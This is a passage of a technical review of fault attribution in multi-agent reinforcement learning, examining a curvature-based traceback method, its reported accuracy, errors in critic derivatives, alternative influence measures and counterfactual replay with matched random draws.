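The gradient $g_{ij}$ points in the direction in which a change in $j$'s action raises $i$'s cost fastest. Its length, $G_{ij}$, measures how sensitive the cost is. The matrix $H_{ij}$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the action changes. Shefin and colleagues combine the two into one number:

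$$D_{ij} = g_{ij}^\top H_{ij}\, g_{ij}.$$

If $D_{ij}$ is positive, the state is amplifying: the cost becomes more sensitive as $j$'s action moves further in the harmful direction, so each extra bit of error does more damage than the one before. A small move of $\epsilon g_{ij}$ changes the squared length of the gradient by about $2\epsilon D_{ij}$.

Suppose $j$'s action is a single number $a$, currently 1. If the cost is $a^2$, the slope is 2, the second derivative is 2 and $D$ is 8. Moving $a$ to 1.1 raises the slope to 2.2. If the cost is $\log(1+a)$ instead, the slope is 0.5, the second derivative is −0.25 and $D$ is about −0.06. Moving $a$ to 1.1 lowers the slope to 0.476, so the state is not amplifying.

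When an action has several parts, $D_{ij}$ reflects only the curvature in the direction of the gradient. This saves computation, because one can compute the product $H_{ij}\,g_{ij}$ without computing all of $H_{ij}$. Replacing the cost with the estimated reward reverses the signs of both derivatives and therefore of $D_{ij}$, so code that confuses the two would treat the wrong states as amplifying.

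### From the flagged agent to its source

To decide which teammate disturbed agent $i$, the second stage looks at a short window that ends at $i$'s onset. In the published examples the window is five steps long. Each teammate gets a score:

$$S_{j\to i} = \sum_{t} w_t \; e_{j,t} \; \mathbf{1}[D_{ij,t} > 0].$$

Here $e_{j,t}$ is the excess error, the amount by which agent $j$'s own Taylor remainder exceeds its normal level at step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is larger for more recent steps. The last factor is 1 in an amplifying state and 0 otherwise, so it works as a filter. The traceback then runs as a loop:

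1. Start from the first agent flagged.
2. Calculate the score of every teammate over the window.
3. Move to the teammate with the highest score.
4. Repeat from there until no teammate has a positive score, and name the agent reached as the source.

For example, suppose the detector flags agent 1 and the window covers three steps.

| | At the alarm | One step before | Two steps before | Score | Score without the filter |
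|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | | |
| Agent 3's excess error | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2's excess error | 1.0 (not amplifying) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

Agent 3 was in an amplifying state at all three steps, so all its errors count, and they add up to $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$. Agent 2 had the largest single error, but its action at that step did not have a growing effect on agent 1's cost, so only its two small errors count. The traceback therefore moves to agent 3. Without the filter, it would have moved to agent 2.

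The filter checks only whether $D$ is positive, and the size of the gradient doesn't enter the score, so the filter can discard a strong influence and keep a weak one. If agent 1's cost were $10a$, agent 2's action would have a large effect, but the filter would exclude it because the second derivative would be zero. If the cost were $0.01a^2$ at $a=1$, the slope would be 500 times smaller, but the state would count as amplifying.

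The trace can loop when agents react to each other. For example, agent 1 may have the highest score for agent 3, and agent 3 the highest for agent 1. An implementation should therefore not visit the same agent twice.

For HATRPO, the derivatives come from a substitute critic fitted to recordings of the team. This critic can learn the effect of an action only if the recordings contain some variation in that action. If agent 3 nearly always moves towards C in a given situation, the recordings hold little evidence about what happens when it moves towards B, and the derivative there mostly reflects how the network extrapolates.

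### The contagion graph

Shefin and colleagues also draw a contagion graph of each failed episode. The agents appear in the order in which the detector flagged them, with arrows from each agent to those it influenced. The labels give four quantities:

- Instability occupancy, shown on each agent, is the number of steps for which its policy stayed unstable. Shefin and colleagues measure it over the 15 steps after the agent's onset.
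- The influence score, shown on each arrow, adds up the gradient lengths $G_{ij}$ over the amplifying steps in the window.
- The critical rate is the percentage of steps in the window that were amplifying. In the worked example it would be 100% for agent 3 and 67% for agent 2.
- A number of steps shows how long the influence took to spread.

An agent can have more than one incoming arrow. Shefin and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 0.5 for including secondary influences. If the cutoff is relative to the strongest influence, agent 2 would get no arrow in the worked example, because 0.125 is 14% of 0.9.

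The graph gives an engineer more detail than the agent's name alone. If there is a single strong arrow from agent 3 to agent 1, the engineer might look at how agent 1 reacts to agent 3. Several arrows of similar strength suggest that the traceback only narrowly favored one agent. But the influence score on an arrow adds up gradients, while the traceback score adds up excess errors, so the thickest arrow may not lead to the agent identified by the traceback.

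### How often the traceback names the attacked agent

Shefin and colleagues used 500 base episodes for each Simple Spread team size and 100 for SMAC. They forced one agent to take the worst available action and checked whether the method identified that agent. In the table, the correction rate is the share of downstream-first cases that the traceback corrected, and the combined accuracy covers both stages. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that every wrong first alarm was a downstream-first case and that the traceback never changed a correct alarm.

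| Team | First alarm correct | Correction rate | Combined accuracy, reported | Combined accuracy, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
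| SMAC, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| SMAC, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The second stage improved every team's accuracy by 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points, but most of the accuracy still comes from the first alarm.

For SMAC with MADDPG, the reported figures don't fit together. The first alarm was wrong in 16% of cases, and correcting 70.8% of those should add 11.3 points to the accuracy, but the combined accuracy rose by only 4.2. The traceback may also have overturned correct alarms, which it would have had to do in about 7% of all cases, or one in 12 of those with a correct first alarm. Alternatively, many of the wrong alarms may not have been counted as downstream-first, in which case only about 6% of all cases were.

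There may also be a reporting error, since the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, Shefin and colleagues give a correction rate of 70.8% to 76.9% for SMAC and an improvement of 4.7 to 8.2 points for MADDPG. In the table, the lower SMAC figure is 67.7% and the largest MADDPG improvement is 4.7 points.

The difference between the first two explanations matters in practice because nobody knows which alarms are wrong in a deployed team, so the traceback has to run on all of them. For the three-agent HATRPO team, correcting two-thirds of the errors gains 0.6 points, but overturning 0.6% of the correct alarms would cancel that gain.

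Shefin and colleagues attribute the five-agent team's lower correction rates to the way influence spreads. They argue that Simple Spread links its agents loosely, while focus fire in SMAC ties them tightly together. Their table gives only weak support for this. With three agents, Simple Spread and SMAC have almost the same correction rates: 66.9% and 70.8% for MADDPG, and 66.7% and 67.7% for HATRPO. The large drop comes with the move from three agents to five, and part of it occurs because there are more agents to choose from. Someone who knew the first alarm was wrong and guessed among the other agents would be right half the time in a team of three and a quarter of the time in a team of five. Compared with guessing, the five-agent rates of 40.1% and 48.6% are at least as good as the three-agent rates.

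Shefin and colleagues report no competing method because, they say, earlier work, including the 2023 detector by Kazari and colleagues, flags anomalies without trying to name the first agent responsible. That is true, but some simple rules would have provided a more demanding comparison. One is to choose the agent with the most extreme calibrated score. Another is to run the same traceback without the curvature filter, which would show whether the derivatives contribute anything beyond the excess errors.

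The number of independent cases is also smaller than it may look. An accuracy of 94.8% cannot come from 100 episodes, so the percentages probably count several attacked versions of each base episode. These versions share a starting position and much of their history, so a method that fails on one may well fail on the others.

### Attacks at critical and robust moments

A separate experiment tested whether the derivatives predict how much one agent can disturb another. For each ordered pair of agents, Shefin and colleagues chose a "critical" moment, when $G_{ij}$ was high and $D_{ij}$ was positive, and a "robust" moment in the same episode, when $G_{ij}$ was low and $D_{ij}$ was zero or negative. They forced agent $j$ to take an attack action of the same strength at each moment and compared what followed over windows of equal length. Three agents form six ordered pairs, so 500 episodes produced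 6,000 attacked runs. Five agents form 20 pairs, which gave 20,000 runs, and the 100 SMAC episodes gave 1,200.

If the derivatives carry no information, the attack at the critical moment should have the larger effect about half the time. The table shows how often it did on each of three measures.

| Team | Larger fall in reward | Larger fall in estimated value | Longer instability |
|---|---|---|---|
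| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 48.4% | 51.2% | 77.7% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 62.3% | 59.6% | 74.0% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 51.2% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 56.6% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| SMAC, MADDPG | 47.7% | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| SMAC, HATRPO | 52.7% | 45.7% | 59.7% |

In Simple Spread, the derivatives predict quite well which attack will leave a teammate's policy unstable for longer. In SMAC, they predict this correctly for 54.5% of 600 pairs of runs, which is little better than chance. That would be about two standard errors above 50% if the pairs were independent, but they come from only 100 episodes, so the evidence is weaker.

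Shefin and colleagues conclude that the derivatives reveal a vulnerability that reward and estimated value do not. They report that instability outperforms these two measures by more than 20 points in most cases, but in their table it does so in five of the 12 comparisons. The results can also be read less favourably. The gradient $g_{ij}$ is supposed to measure how strongly agent $j$'s action affects the value that agent $i$'s critic estimates. If it did so reliably, attacks at critical moments should reduce that value more. For the MADDPG teams, they did so in 49.9% to 53.2% of cases, which is roughly chance. The reward hardly differed either, so an attack on a MADDPG team does no more harm at a critical moment.

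Critical and robust moments differ in both $G$ and $D$, so the experiment can't show whether the curvature adds anything to the gradient. Testing moments with a high gradient and negative curvature would separate the two effects. The two kinds of moment may also tend to occur at different times. If critical moments come early in an episode of Simple Spread, while the agents are still travelling, a longer disturbance may have more to do with the phase of the task than with the critic.

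One of the published episodes shows why we cannot settle this from the contagion graph. Shefin and colleagues attacked agent 2 in a three-agent team, first at a critical moment for agent 0 and then at a robust one. After the critical attack, agent 0's Taylor remainder rose sharply and stayed high for many steps. After the robust attack, it rose less and recovered sooner. The longer instability is the only real finding. The arrow from agent 2 to agent 0 also had a higher influence score and critical rate in the critical case, but largely because the researchers had chosen that moment for its high gradient and positive curvature.

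In SMAC with MADDPG, the derivatives barely predict which attacks destabilise a teammate, but the traceback still corrected 70.8% of the downstream-first cases. Shefin and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust to noisy signals. It could equally mean that the corrections come mostly from the excess errors and that the curvature filter contributes little.

### Value is not the same as influence

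The critic estimates future reward, which is only indirectly related to how agents affect each other. Agent 3 can change agent 2's behaviour without changing the value much. For instance, if landmarks B and C are equally close to both agents, agent 3 may take B, so that agent 2 goes to C instead. The team still covers the same landmarks and the expected reward is about the same, so the gradient may be close to zero even though agent 2 has completely changed course.

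The opposite can also happen. Suppose agent 1 sits on landmark A and would stay there whatever agent 3 did. Moving agent 3 away from C lowers the reward that all three agents share, so the estimate from agent 1's critic changes a lot even though agent 1's behavior does not.

A shared reward makes it seriously difficult to trace one agent's influence on another through their critics. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent its own critic so that agents could have different or even conflicting rewards. With a shared reward, perfectly accurate critics would all be the same function. The derivative with respect to agent 3's action would then be the same in agent 1's critic as in agent 2's, and it would measure agent 3's effect on the team rather than on a particular teammate. In SMAC the agents share one reward. In Simple Spread the individual collision penalties make the critics differ somewhat.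 Any other differences between learned critics come from training errors, which could look like influence in the traceback.

### Errors in the derivatives

The derivatives may be unreliable even as a guide to value. MADDPG trains each critic to predict reward and improves each agent's policy using the critic's derivative with respect to that agent's own action. The traceback uses the derivative with respect to a teammate's action, which MADDPG never uses, so a large error in that derivative could go unnoticed during training.

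*Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) explains that accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives. A critic can match the true values at any finite number of points and have completely different gradients there. Suppose the true value of an action $a$ is $a$, and the critic has learned $a + 0.01\sin(1000a)$. The critic is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11 when it should be 1, and its second derivative varies between −10,000 and 10,000 when it should be 0. Real critics are unlikely to oscillate this fast, but the example shows why errors grow with each differentiation. The problem is therefore worst for the curvature filter, which relies on second derivatives.

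Saglam and Kalogerias avoid differentiating the critic when they train agents. They compare its value at two nearby actions instead:

$$\frac{Q(s, a+\mu u) - Q(s, a)}{\mu}\, u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ sets the size of the step, and they average the result over many directions. The same idea would work for diagnosis. With a step of 0.5 in the example, the estimated slope is wrong by at most 0.04. A similar comparison of three points gives the curvature to within 0.16, so an investigator could treat anything smaller as zero. The step must not be too large, because a long step also smooths over real bends in the value. Saglam and Kalogerias prove an error bound with one part that shrinks as the step grows and another that grows with it.

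Randomness in the environment adds to the problem. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) argue that this randomness affects the gradients as well as the rewards, especially when actions have many dimensions. Their method trains a critic on both rewards and gradients, using a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. One could train a diagnostic critic the same way, but building the model takes extra work and introduces its own errors.

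The choice of network can make the curvature filter meaningless. Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network built from them consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, and *SmoothHess* (2023) points out that its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. If the cost is the negative of such a critic's output, $D_{ij}$ is zero too and no state counts as amplifying. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) warned that a critic's gradient is not guaranteed to match the true gradient well, and that the problem is particularly severe with ReLUs.

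*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) describes a simple fix, which is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, during the analysis only and leave the learned weights unchanged. The result then depends on $\beta$, because the curve's second derivative at $x=0$ is $\beta/4$. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 makes the bend ten times as sharp and confines it to a much narrower range of inputs. *SmoothHess* instead averages the network's output over nearby inputs, which lets the user choose the size of the neighbourhood directly. With either method, an investigator should check that the sign of $D_{ij}$ doesn't depend on the amount of smoothing.

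Discrete actions complicate this further. In Simple Spread and SMAC, an agent picks one action from a list, so it can't change its action slightly. The critic receives the choice as a row of zeros with a single one, but the derivative describes what the network would output for a mixture of actions, such as 98% "left" and 2% "right". Shefin and colleagues attribute MADDPG's weaker results to this approximation and to the algorithm's exploration noise. They suggest adjusting how closely the approximation resembles a single choice during training, or fitting a separate critic for the analysis. They credit HATRPO's better results to more stable training, although HATRPO's derivatives come from the substitute critic, not the one used in training.

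All these errors are likely to be largest after a fault, because a fault can take the team into states it rarely visited in training. Detectors trained on healthy episodes have the same problem, but it is worse for the traceback, which has to rely on the critic in the steps around an alarm.

### When the source has a low score

The traceback score has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the quality of the critic. The score is the filter multiplied by the candidate's own excess error, so a source agent whose Taylor remainder barely changes gets a low score however much damage it does. In the worked example, suppose agent 3's actions are as harmful as before but its excess errors are a tenth as large (0.04, 0.06 and 0.08). Its score drops from 0.9 to 0.09, below agent 2's 0.125, and the traceback moves to agent 2.

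This is most likely in downstream-first cases. The source often fails to trigger the first alarm because its deviation score is low, and the traceback then uses that same score to look for the source.

In the five-agent episode where the detector flagged agent 1 first, the traceback still identified agent 3, even though agent 3's remainder was low. Shefin and colleagues attribute this to the curvature filter, the recent window and the influence score, which sums gradients instead of excess errors. It is therefore unclear whether the excess-error score alone would have found agent 3 in that episode.

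A different deviation score could solve this problem. If the score measured how unlikely an agent's action was under its own policy, as in the test by Gauthier and colleagues, a forced action would usually produce a large score immediately, and the attacked agent would often stand out without any traceback.

### One source at a time

Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure has a single source. The traceback follows one teammate at each step and ends at one agent. If separate faults in agents 2 and 3 both disturb agent 1, the traceback picks whichever has the higher score and leaves the other unrepaired. When influence is spread over several agents, they recommend a longer window and a graph with more than one incoming arrow per agent. These changes would show both candidates, but not whether both faults were needed for the failure or either alone was enough.

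The paper lists several other limits: the method needs a differentiable critic, its gradients only approximate real influence, and its results depend on the thresholds and the window. A longer window can reach back to an early fault, but it also takes in more steps at which healthy agents happened to have high scores.

The method is also limited by the computation it requires, although the traceback needs less than a full graph does. A graph of a five-agent team may require the curvature for 20 ordered pairs at every step. Tracing back from one flagged agent requires it for four teammates over five steps, or 20 calculations in all. A traffic grid with 100 junctions has 9,900 ordered pairs. Shefin and colleagues plan to look for estimates that need less computation, allow for several sources of failure, make the method less sensitive to errors in the critic and run it while a team is operating.

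### Other measures of influence

One alternative measures how an agent changes its teammates' behaviour directly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what agent $i$ is likely to do given agent $j$'s actual action with what it would be likely to do on average over the actions $j$ could have taken:

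$$c_{j\to i} = \mathrm{KL}\!\left[\, p(a_i \mid a_j, s_i) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde a_j} p(a_i \mid \tilde a_j, s_i)\, p(\tilde a_j \mid s_i) \right].$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s observation, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose agent 3 normally heads for C 90% of the time and for B 10% of the time. Agent 2 leaves B with probability 0.8 if agent 3 heads there and 0.1 if it doesn't, so on average it leaves with probability 0.17. Agent 3's influence on agent 2 is about 0.95 when it heads for B and about 0.02 when it heads for C. This measure would detect the case where the agents swap landmarks and the expected reward stays the same.

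Jaques and colleagues developed the measure to reward agents for influencing each other during training, not to diagnose failures. They point out that the calculation must hold fixed both what agent $i$ observes and its memory of earlier steps. Otherwise, two agents that react to the same event could seem to influence each other. When an action affects another agent only a step later, as in Simple Spread, the calculation also requires a simulator or a learned model to predict what agent $i$ would have observed after each alternative action.

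They also found that influence comes in short bursts. In their experiments with communicating agents, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. This supports looking at a short window around an alarm, as Shefin and colleagues do, because an average over the whole episode could hide a burst.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* also measures influence on teammates' policies, without needing rewards or a critic. It uses Shapley values, which divide an effect among agents by averaging each agent's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. This could help when several teammates affect agent 1 at once, since the traceback picks the highest score in that case.

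A critic can also measure influence without derivatives. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try every action agent $j$ could take and subtract the lowest resulting value for agent $i$ from the highest:

$$U_{j\to i}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_{-j}, a_j) - \min_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_{-j}, a_j),$$

where $a_{-j}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay the same. With five possible actions, this takes five evaluations of the critic and uses only actions that exist. The error also has a limit. If the critic's values are never wrong by more than some amount, the averages of $U$ that Pieroth and colleagues use are never wrong by more than twice that amount. No such guarantee holds for the gradient, as the oscillating critic showed.

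Pieroth and colleagues tested the measure in a coin-collecting game with three agents. Agents 2 and 3 lost two points when agent 1 took one of their coins, and agent 3 also lost two points when agent 2 took one of its coins. The estimates reflected these rules, with agent 1 strongly influencing all three agents, agent 2 mainly influencing itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly influencing itself. In a second test with randomly generated environments, imperfect critics made independent agents appear to influence each other, because any error in the values creates a gap between the highest and the lowest. The measure worked in the coin game because each agent had its own reward. With a shared reward, it would have the same weakness as the gradient, since accurate critics would again be identical.

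Another drawback for diagnosis is that $U$ measures what an agent could do, not what it did, so a healthy agent in a key position would rank high throughout the episode. A more useful measure would compare the value of agent $j$'s actual action with that of the action its policy would have chosen from correct inputs. If the policy always picks the same action in the same situation, this difference is zero for a healthy agent, however influential it is.

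## Replaying the episode with one agent's action changed

A critic can only estimate how an episode would have gone if an agent had acted differently. With a simulator, an investigator can run the episode again with that agent's action changed and see what happens. This is counterfactual replay, and it has five steps:

1. Restore the simulator to its recorded state just before step $t$, along with each agent's memory of earlier steps.
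2. Replace agent $i$'s action at step $t$, usually with the one its policy would have chosen with working sensors and correct messages.
3. Give every random event the same random number as in the recording.
4. Let all the agents, including agent $i$, choose their later actions with their own policies.
5. Compare the outcome with the recorded one.

If the simulator can't load a saved state, the investigator can start it from the original seed and make the agents repeat their recorded actions up to step $t$. Running the episode once with nothing changed is a useful check, because a setup that doesn't reproduce the failure can't show what would have prevented it. If a fault lasts several steps, the investigator should correct the action at every one of them, or the remaining bad actions may still cause the failure.

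### Keeping the random draws the same

Suppose a faulty lane change leads to a crash 30% of the time, and the healthy action 10% of the time. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the vehicles crash if the number is below 0.3 after the faulty action or below 0.1 after the healthy one. If the number in the recorded crash was 0.25, the healthy action would have prevented the crash, but if it was 0.05, the vehicles would have crashed anyway.

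With fresh draws, the investigator learns only that the fault raises the probability of a crash by 20 percentage points. That helps in deciding how urgently to repair the fault, but it leaves open whether the fault caused this particular crash. Fresh draws also make the comparison noisier. If $X$ and $Y$ are the outcomes of the two runs, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

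Matched draws usually make the two outcomes rise and fall together, so their covariance is positive and the variance of their difference shrinks. In the crash example, this variance falls from 0.30 to 0.16, so the same precision takes about half as many replays. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, matched the draws in disease models and needed less than a tenth as many simulations in some applications.

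Reusing the seed is often not enough to match the draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that most simulators take random numbers from one sequence as the program needs them. In their example, a vaccine prevents one person's infection, so the program no longer draws that person's incubation period. The next person then gets a different number and may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. The same can happen in a simulated battle if a correction keeps a unit alive, because its extra shots use up numbers that would have gone to other units.

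Computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent 2, action, step 6", prevents extra events from changing the other numbers. This needn't slow the simulator much. Excluding the time to compute the labels, one suitable generator takes about twice as long as the widely used Mersenne Twister, and another is about 5% faster than the Mersenne Twister.

If a correction makes cars reach a junction in a different order, labelling a random draw "third car to arrive" ties the number to the place in the queue, while labelling it "car 52" ties it to the car. Buffalo and colleagues consider this choice a modelling decision that no program can make automatically. Either way, the label must leave out anything the correction could change, such as the length of the queue. A simple test is to add an unnecessary draw to the rerun. If anything else changes, the draws are not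 properly matched.

### When the random draws are unknown

For recordings of real traffic, there may be no exact simulator. An investigator can instead train a model to predict the next state, but its errors accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets all 25 steps of a Simple Spread episode right in 78% of runs. Like detectors and critics, it may also be less accurate in the unfamiliar states that follow a fault.

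The random numbers are missing too, so the investigator has to sample values that fit the recording. As noted earlier, models that fit the same process equally well can still disagree about what would have happened. An example with three possible moves shows why:

| | Up | Down | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the recorded situation | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Probability in the rerun | 40% | 40% | 20% |

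In the recording, the agent moved down. Whether it would do so again in the rerun depends on how the random number selects a move, and both of the following methods match the policy's probabilities exactly. If low numbers select up, middle numbers down and high numbers straight, the recorded number was between 0.2 and 0.5. In the rerun, numbers below 0.4 select up, so the agent moves up with a probability of two-thirds. If low numbers instead select down and middle numbers up, the recorded number was below 0.3, and the agent certainly moves down again.

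*Agent-Specific Effects* resolves this with an assumption called noise monotonicity. It requires a fixed ranking of the possible results, such as up, down, straight, so that in any given situation a higher random number never gives a result earlier in the ranking. With the ranking fixed, the recording and the probabilities determine a single answer. The assumption doesn't restrict which policies or environments one can model, but someone has to choose the ranking. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a different model, called Gumbel-Max, so two investigators with the same recording could reach different conclusions depending on which model they use. A developer who has the simulator and matched draws needs neither assumption.

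### Effects that pass through teammates

The total counterfactual effect of a new action $a$ is the outcome it would have led to, minus the recorded outcome:

$$\mathrm{TCFE}_a = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the recording, $Y(\tau)$ is its outcome, and $Y_a$ is the outcome when the agent takes action $a$ and every agent is free to respond. The expectation averages over the random numbers that fit the recording. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the effect for a failed episode is the probability that the new action would have led to success.

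To measure how much of this effect passes through particular agents, *Agent-Specific Effects* compares three parallel versions of the episode:

- In the corrected run, the agent takes the new action and everyone responds.
- In the recorded run, the agent takes its original action.
- In the mixed run, the agent takes its original action, but afterwards the chosen agents repeat what they did in the corrected run. All other agents repeat what they did in the recorded run.

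The agent-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed run minus the recorded outcome.

In the earlier Simple Spread example, agent 3's faulty move towards B drives agent 2 off that landmark, and agent 2 gets only halfway to C, which is one unit away. Agent 1 stays on A throughout. We assume that each move covers 0.05 units and ignore momentum and collisions.

| Run | Agent 3 at step $t$ | Agent 2 afterwards | Agent 3 afterwards | Final reward | Change |
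|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Faulty | Recorded | Recorded | −0.5 | |
| Corrected | Healthy | Responds | Responds | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mixed, agents 2 and 3 | Faulty | As in corrected run | As in corrected run | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Mixed, agent 2 only | Faulty | As in corrected run | Recorded | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Mixed, agent 3 only | Faulty | Recorded | As in corrected run | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Later actions frozen | Healthy | Recorded | Recorded | −0.6 | −0.1 |

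The total effect is 0.5, and 0.4 of it passes through the later actions of agents 2 and 3 together. Neither agent's later actions help on their own. If only agent 2 behaves as in the corrected run, it stays on B, agent 3 also goes to B, and no agent heads for C.

In the last row, an investigator corrects the fault but replays all the agents' recorded actions afterwards. Agent 2 still leaves B, although it no longer has a reason to, and agent 3 repeats moves that now take it to the wrong place. The correction seems to lower the reward by 0.1 when it would have raised it by 0.5, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that the fault did no harm.

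Freezing only some of the agents can mislead too. The sepsis experiment in *Agent-Specific Effects* simulates a patient whom an AI and a clinician treat together. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments and the clinician may override it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. To measure the effect that passes through the clinician, one could change the AI's recommendation, freeze its later ones and let the clinician respond. But this gives a positive effect even when the clinician always follows the AI, because the new treatment itself helps the patient. The agent-specific effect is correctly zero in that case.

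The experiment used 100 failed treatments for each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, and 9,197 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. This share may differ for ordinary mistakes, because the experiment included only actions with large total effects.

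An experiment called Graph tested how errors in the model affect these estimates. Six agents cross a small network and should end up with two at each of three exits. They act at random between 5% and 30% of the time, depending on the agent. The test used 854 alternative actions from 500 failed runs, selected for having a total effect of at least 0.75. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed rates of random action were wrong by up to five percentage points. Choosing the wrong ranking for noise monotonicity could cause large errors, but reversing the correct ranking caused little error. In theory, a reversed ranking matches the results in exactly the same way, so the remaining error probably came from sampling. In the sepsis experiment, where the correct ranking is unknown, five other randomly chosen rankings led to similar conclusions.

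### Separating agents from the environment

In the Simple Spread example, 0.4 of the total effect of 0.5 passes through later actions. The remaining 0.1 comes from agent 3's position: even if everyone acts as in the corrected run, the faulty move leaves agent 3 0.1 units short of C. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this kind of split always works:

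$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through later actions} - \text{reverse state effect}.$$

The reverse state effect is the change in reward from undoing only the correction in the corrected run while keeping everyone's later actions. In the example, the reward falls from 0 to −0.1, so the equation becomes $0.5 = 0.4 - (-0.1)$. The parts would not add up to 0.5 under the more natural method of correcting the action and freezing everything afterwards, as in the last row of the table, because $0.4 - 0.1$ is only 0.3.

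In one case from the sepsis simulation, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. Of this effect on the probability of success, 0.374 passes through the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and 0.446 through the patient's state.

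Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values, described earlier, to divide the first part between the agents. They attribute about 0.22 to the AI's later responses and about 0.16 to the clinician's. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should receive only 73.5% of the blame for the decision. But the total effect matters more for finding a source agent, because correcting the source's action also removes the harm it would have caused through its teammates.

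The method divides the second part among the patient's states according to how much each one reduces uncertainty about the effect. In this case, nearly all of it goes to the state at step 13. This division depends on randomness, so the method doesn't divide the second part when both the environment and the policies are deterministic.

A grid-world experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues shows why a large total effect doesn't identify the source. A language model plans the work of two trained actors, which carry coloured objects to delivery points and incur random penalties on the way. In the recorded episode, both actors deliver pink objects and the total reward is 183.2. The researchers first change actor 2's action so that it picks up a green object, contrary to the planner's instruction. The planner responds by sending it to the green delivery point. Then, without intervening on actor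 2, they change the planner's instruction so that it directs actor 2 to pick up the green object.

The total effect is the same in both cases, because the actors do the same things. Changing actor 2's own action affects the outcome partly through the environment and partly through actor 2's later actions. Changing the planner's instruction affects it only through actor 2, because the planner can't move anything itself. If picking up the pink object had been a mistake, correcting either the planner or actor 2 would have fixed it, so one would still have to check whether the planner gave a bad instruction or actor 2 ignored a good one.

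Random draws can also change the result of a rerun. In sample reruns from the two experiments, the actors make the same moves, but the total reward is 199.0 in one and 209.0 in the other. Actor 2's new route passes through cells it never entered in the recording, so the penalties in those cells vary between samples. Such cases require averaging over many samples, and Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100.

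### Why a large share doesn't prove fault

Suppose the lights at junction A develop a fault. Junction B is healthy but reacts to the unusual traffic, and the roads become gridlocked. An investigator restores the actions that A, B or both would have taken in a fault-free run, and replays all other actions as recorded. Restoring A's actions lowers the probability of gridlock by 0.90, restoring B's lowers it by 0.60, and restoring both lowers it by 0.92. The Shapley shares average the two possible orders:

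$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.92 - 0.60) = 0.61,$$
$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.92 - 0.90) = 0.31.$$

B receives a third of the total even though it followed its policy throughout. Its share is accurate in the sense that different actions by B would have helped. But B had no fault to repair, so contributing to the failure doesn't prove that an agent started it.

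The result changes if the investigator uses the healthy replacement defined earlier, the action an agent's policy would choose in the situation it actually faces. B already took that action, so correcting B changes nothing and its share is zero. Correcting A and letting B respond produces the fault-free run and lowers the probability of gridlock by 0.92, which is A's share.

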